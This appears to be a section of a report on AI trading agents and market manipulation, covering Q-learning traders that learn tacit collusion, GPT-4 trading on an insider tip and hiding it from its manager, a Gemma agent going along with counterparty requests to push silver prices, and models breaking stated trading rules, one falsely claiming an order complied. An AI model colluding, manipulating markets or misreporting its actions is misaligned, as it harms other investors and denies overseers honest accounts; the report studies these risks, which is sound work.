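Holding back earns each trader \$2 more per round than competing, at the expense of the people who sell to them at a lower price. It also moves the price further from what the share is worth. Either trader could make an extra \$2.25 by competing for one round while the other holds back. If both then competed in every later round, that trader would earn \$2 less each time, so holding back is the better choice with a discount factor above about 0.53.

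Dou and colleagues found that the simulated traders, which used Q-learning, could learn to collude in two ways, even though they could not communicate and observed only the asset's previous value and price. When there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect information, they did so by using the price to police each other. A price far from the expected level suggested that somebody had traded too much, and the traders responded by competing hard, which cut everyone's profits.

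When random trading was heavy or prices were efficient, the learners colluded because they misjudged large orders, whose results vary more than those of small ones. A learner that did badly with a large order might stop using it and never discover that it was profitable on average, while one that did well kept using it only until the luck averaged out or a bad result made it stop. All the learners therefore drifted towards small orders and earned more together than they would have by competing. The same bias could distort how learners respond to a simulated fine, since one fined early might give up large bids altogether, including honest ones.

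None of the three ways to impose a rule handles this easily. The agents need to be able to buy and sell, their reward contains no outside contract, and every order they send is genuine. A regulator would have to show that each trader bought less than a competitor with the same information would have bought. Making the learner more patient, so that distant fines count, could make matters worse, because Dou and colleagues found that a higher discount factor increased collusion in the markets where learners police each other through prices.

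In the Bloomberg Law column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that the researchers deny there was one. He has a point about the word, and the definition matters in court because antitrust cases traditionally rest on agreement or communication. However, the other investors' simulated losses are the same whether or not the trading is called collusion.

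A more serious limitation is that Dou and colleagues required all their traders to use the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that this helps collusion but is not necessary for it, and that real firms may come to rely on similar models. They describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) summarises a result from a different kind of market that offers some support. Cont and Xiong found that market makers trained with deep reinforcement learning settled on spreads wider than competition would produce.

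### Language models under pressure to profit

A language model can follow a profit goal without any training on trading results. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as an investment manager in a simulated company, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then avoided telling its manager that it had done so.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the researchers gave GPT-4 its role and objective, and that changing the instructions substantially changed how often it made the trade. This is a good reason not to conclude that the model had formed a deceptive aim of its own. It is less reassuring for a firm, because the firm would also give the model a role, an objective and some pressure.

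*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), an unfinished working manuscript, describes a more realistic test. Margolin gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the job of a silver trader at Deutsche Bank, with the goals of serving clients, managing risk and maximizing profit. Its counterparty, UBS, sent messages based on real chats from a lawsuit over silver prices. In each run, UBS asked six times for help pushing the price, and Margolin recorded whether the agent traded in the requested direction.

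| What UBS added to its requests | Requests the agent went along with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 60 |
| A possible gain for both banks | 6 of 60 |
| Credit to the agent for that gain | 11 of 60 |
| A possible loss for both banks | 15 of 60 |
| Blame on the agent for that loss | 20 of 60 |

The agent's own management also put pressure on it. One version of management's memo reported a \$4 million loss and said that another loss would close the desk. In this experiment, management pressure raised trading volume 10- to 19-fold, but only the threat from UBS, which wanted the manipulation, made the agent more likely to go along.

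The result covers one small model, and pooled comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 15 to 20 percentage points. A trade in the requested direction also does not prove that the agent meant to collude. Still, a firm that tests an agent only with the firm's own instructions would miss what other traders might persuade the agent to do.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) also did not find the expected effect of financial pressure. In its simulated commerce, agents whose revenue had fallen over three days were not detectably more likely to send misleading messages. But the estimate is very imprecise, and is compatible with pressure either cutting the odds by almost three-quarters or more than doubling them.

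### Telling the agent the rules

A capable language model can read the rules, so a firm might include them in the model's instructions. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with current models. Each model started with \$100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. Every prompt stated the market's rules, such as a limit on daily price moves or a ban on reselling shares bought the same day. A program then checked each order and rejected any that broke the rules.

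| Model | Orders that broke a trading rule | Sessions without any orders | Rule-breaking orders, excluding those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 42.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 17.2% | 14.3% |

Luo and colleagues count a session without orders as free of violations, which favours models that seldom trade. The last column gives the first figure divided by the share of sessions with orders, which removes this advantage, and the three models then look much alike.

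Some failures occurred because the standard prompt left out details such as how many shares the model had bought that day. But 7.8 per cent of Astra's orders and 12.3 per cent of Claude Fable's were still rejected when the prompt included these details. An older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a price had risen 15.4 per cent, beyond a 10 per cent limit, then tried to sell at that price and claimed that the order complied.

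All three models in the table had more orders rejected when told to maximize profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. The simulated prices differed between these runs, so the comparison does not prove that the profit goal caused the extra rejections.

The program stopped every order it rejected, so the check worked where the written instruction had not. This was possible because checking a price limit takes only arithmetic. A program cannot calculate from a single bid whether the trader will want that bid to fill. A firm might ask a second language model to judge such cases, but it should be careful about what that model reads. Claude Fable accepted more of the forbidden orders when it also saw the trader's explanation, though an explicit instruction to check the rules reduced the error.

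Specific warnings are more effective. Köbis and colleagues added different warnings to dishonest requests and found that an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed after the user's own instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A comparable instruction for a trading agent would have to describe the forbidden conduct, such as repeatedly cancelling large bids after a sale on the other side, because "do not spoof" leaves the agent to judge its own intent.

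### Traders on bonuses

Human traders also work for profit, and many manipulate markets. In the silver chats, someone at UBS asked Deutsche Bank's trader to push through a price level, and the trader replied, "haha yes we need to bust it". Gemma, given the same job with neutral wording, agreed to only one request in 20. This doesn't show that the model is less likely to manipulate than bankers are, because lawyers selected those chats as evidence and nobody knows how many other traders refused.

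Köbis and colleagues gave instructions written by people to 975 human agents and to GPT-4, and paid the humans extra for complying. When told to cheat fully on a die-roll task, 42 per cent of the people complied, while GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. In a second task, which involved underreporting income for tax, the rates were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4. Three other models from 2024 also mostly complied. Newer models may refuse more often, but a Q-learning trader cannot refuse.

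People also respond to penalties they have never experienced. A trader can read that Coscia went to prison and decide not to copy him. Someone who discounts the future by 10 per cent a year still gives a fine two years away 81 per cent of its weight, while the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per second gives almost no weight to a fine even an hour away. A bonus gives the human trader a similar goal, but the trader also has knowledge of the law and often some reluctance to cheat.

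Copies of one agent can also fail together. If a bank employs 100 traders, some will refuse a dishonest order and one may report it, whereas 100 copies of a policy that has learned to spoof will all spoof in the same situations. However, the bank can test that policy on the same opportunity to spoof 10,000 times before it trades and again after every update, which it could never do with a job candidate.
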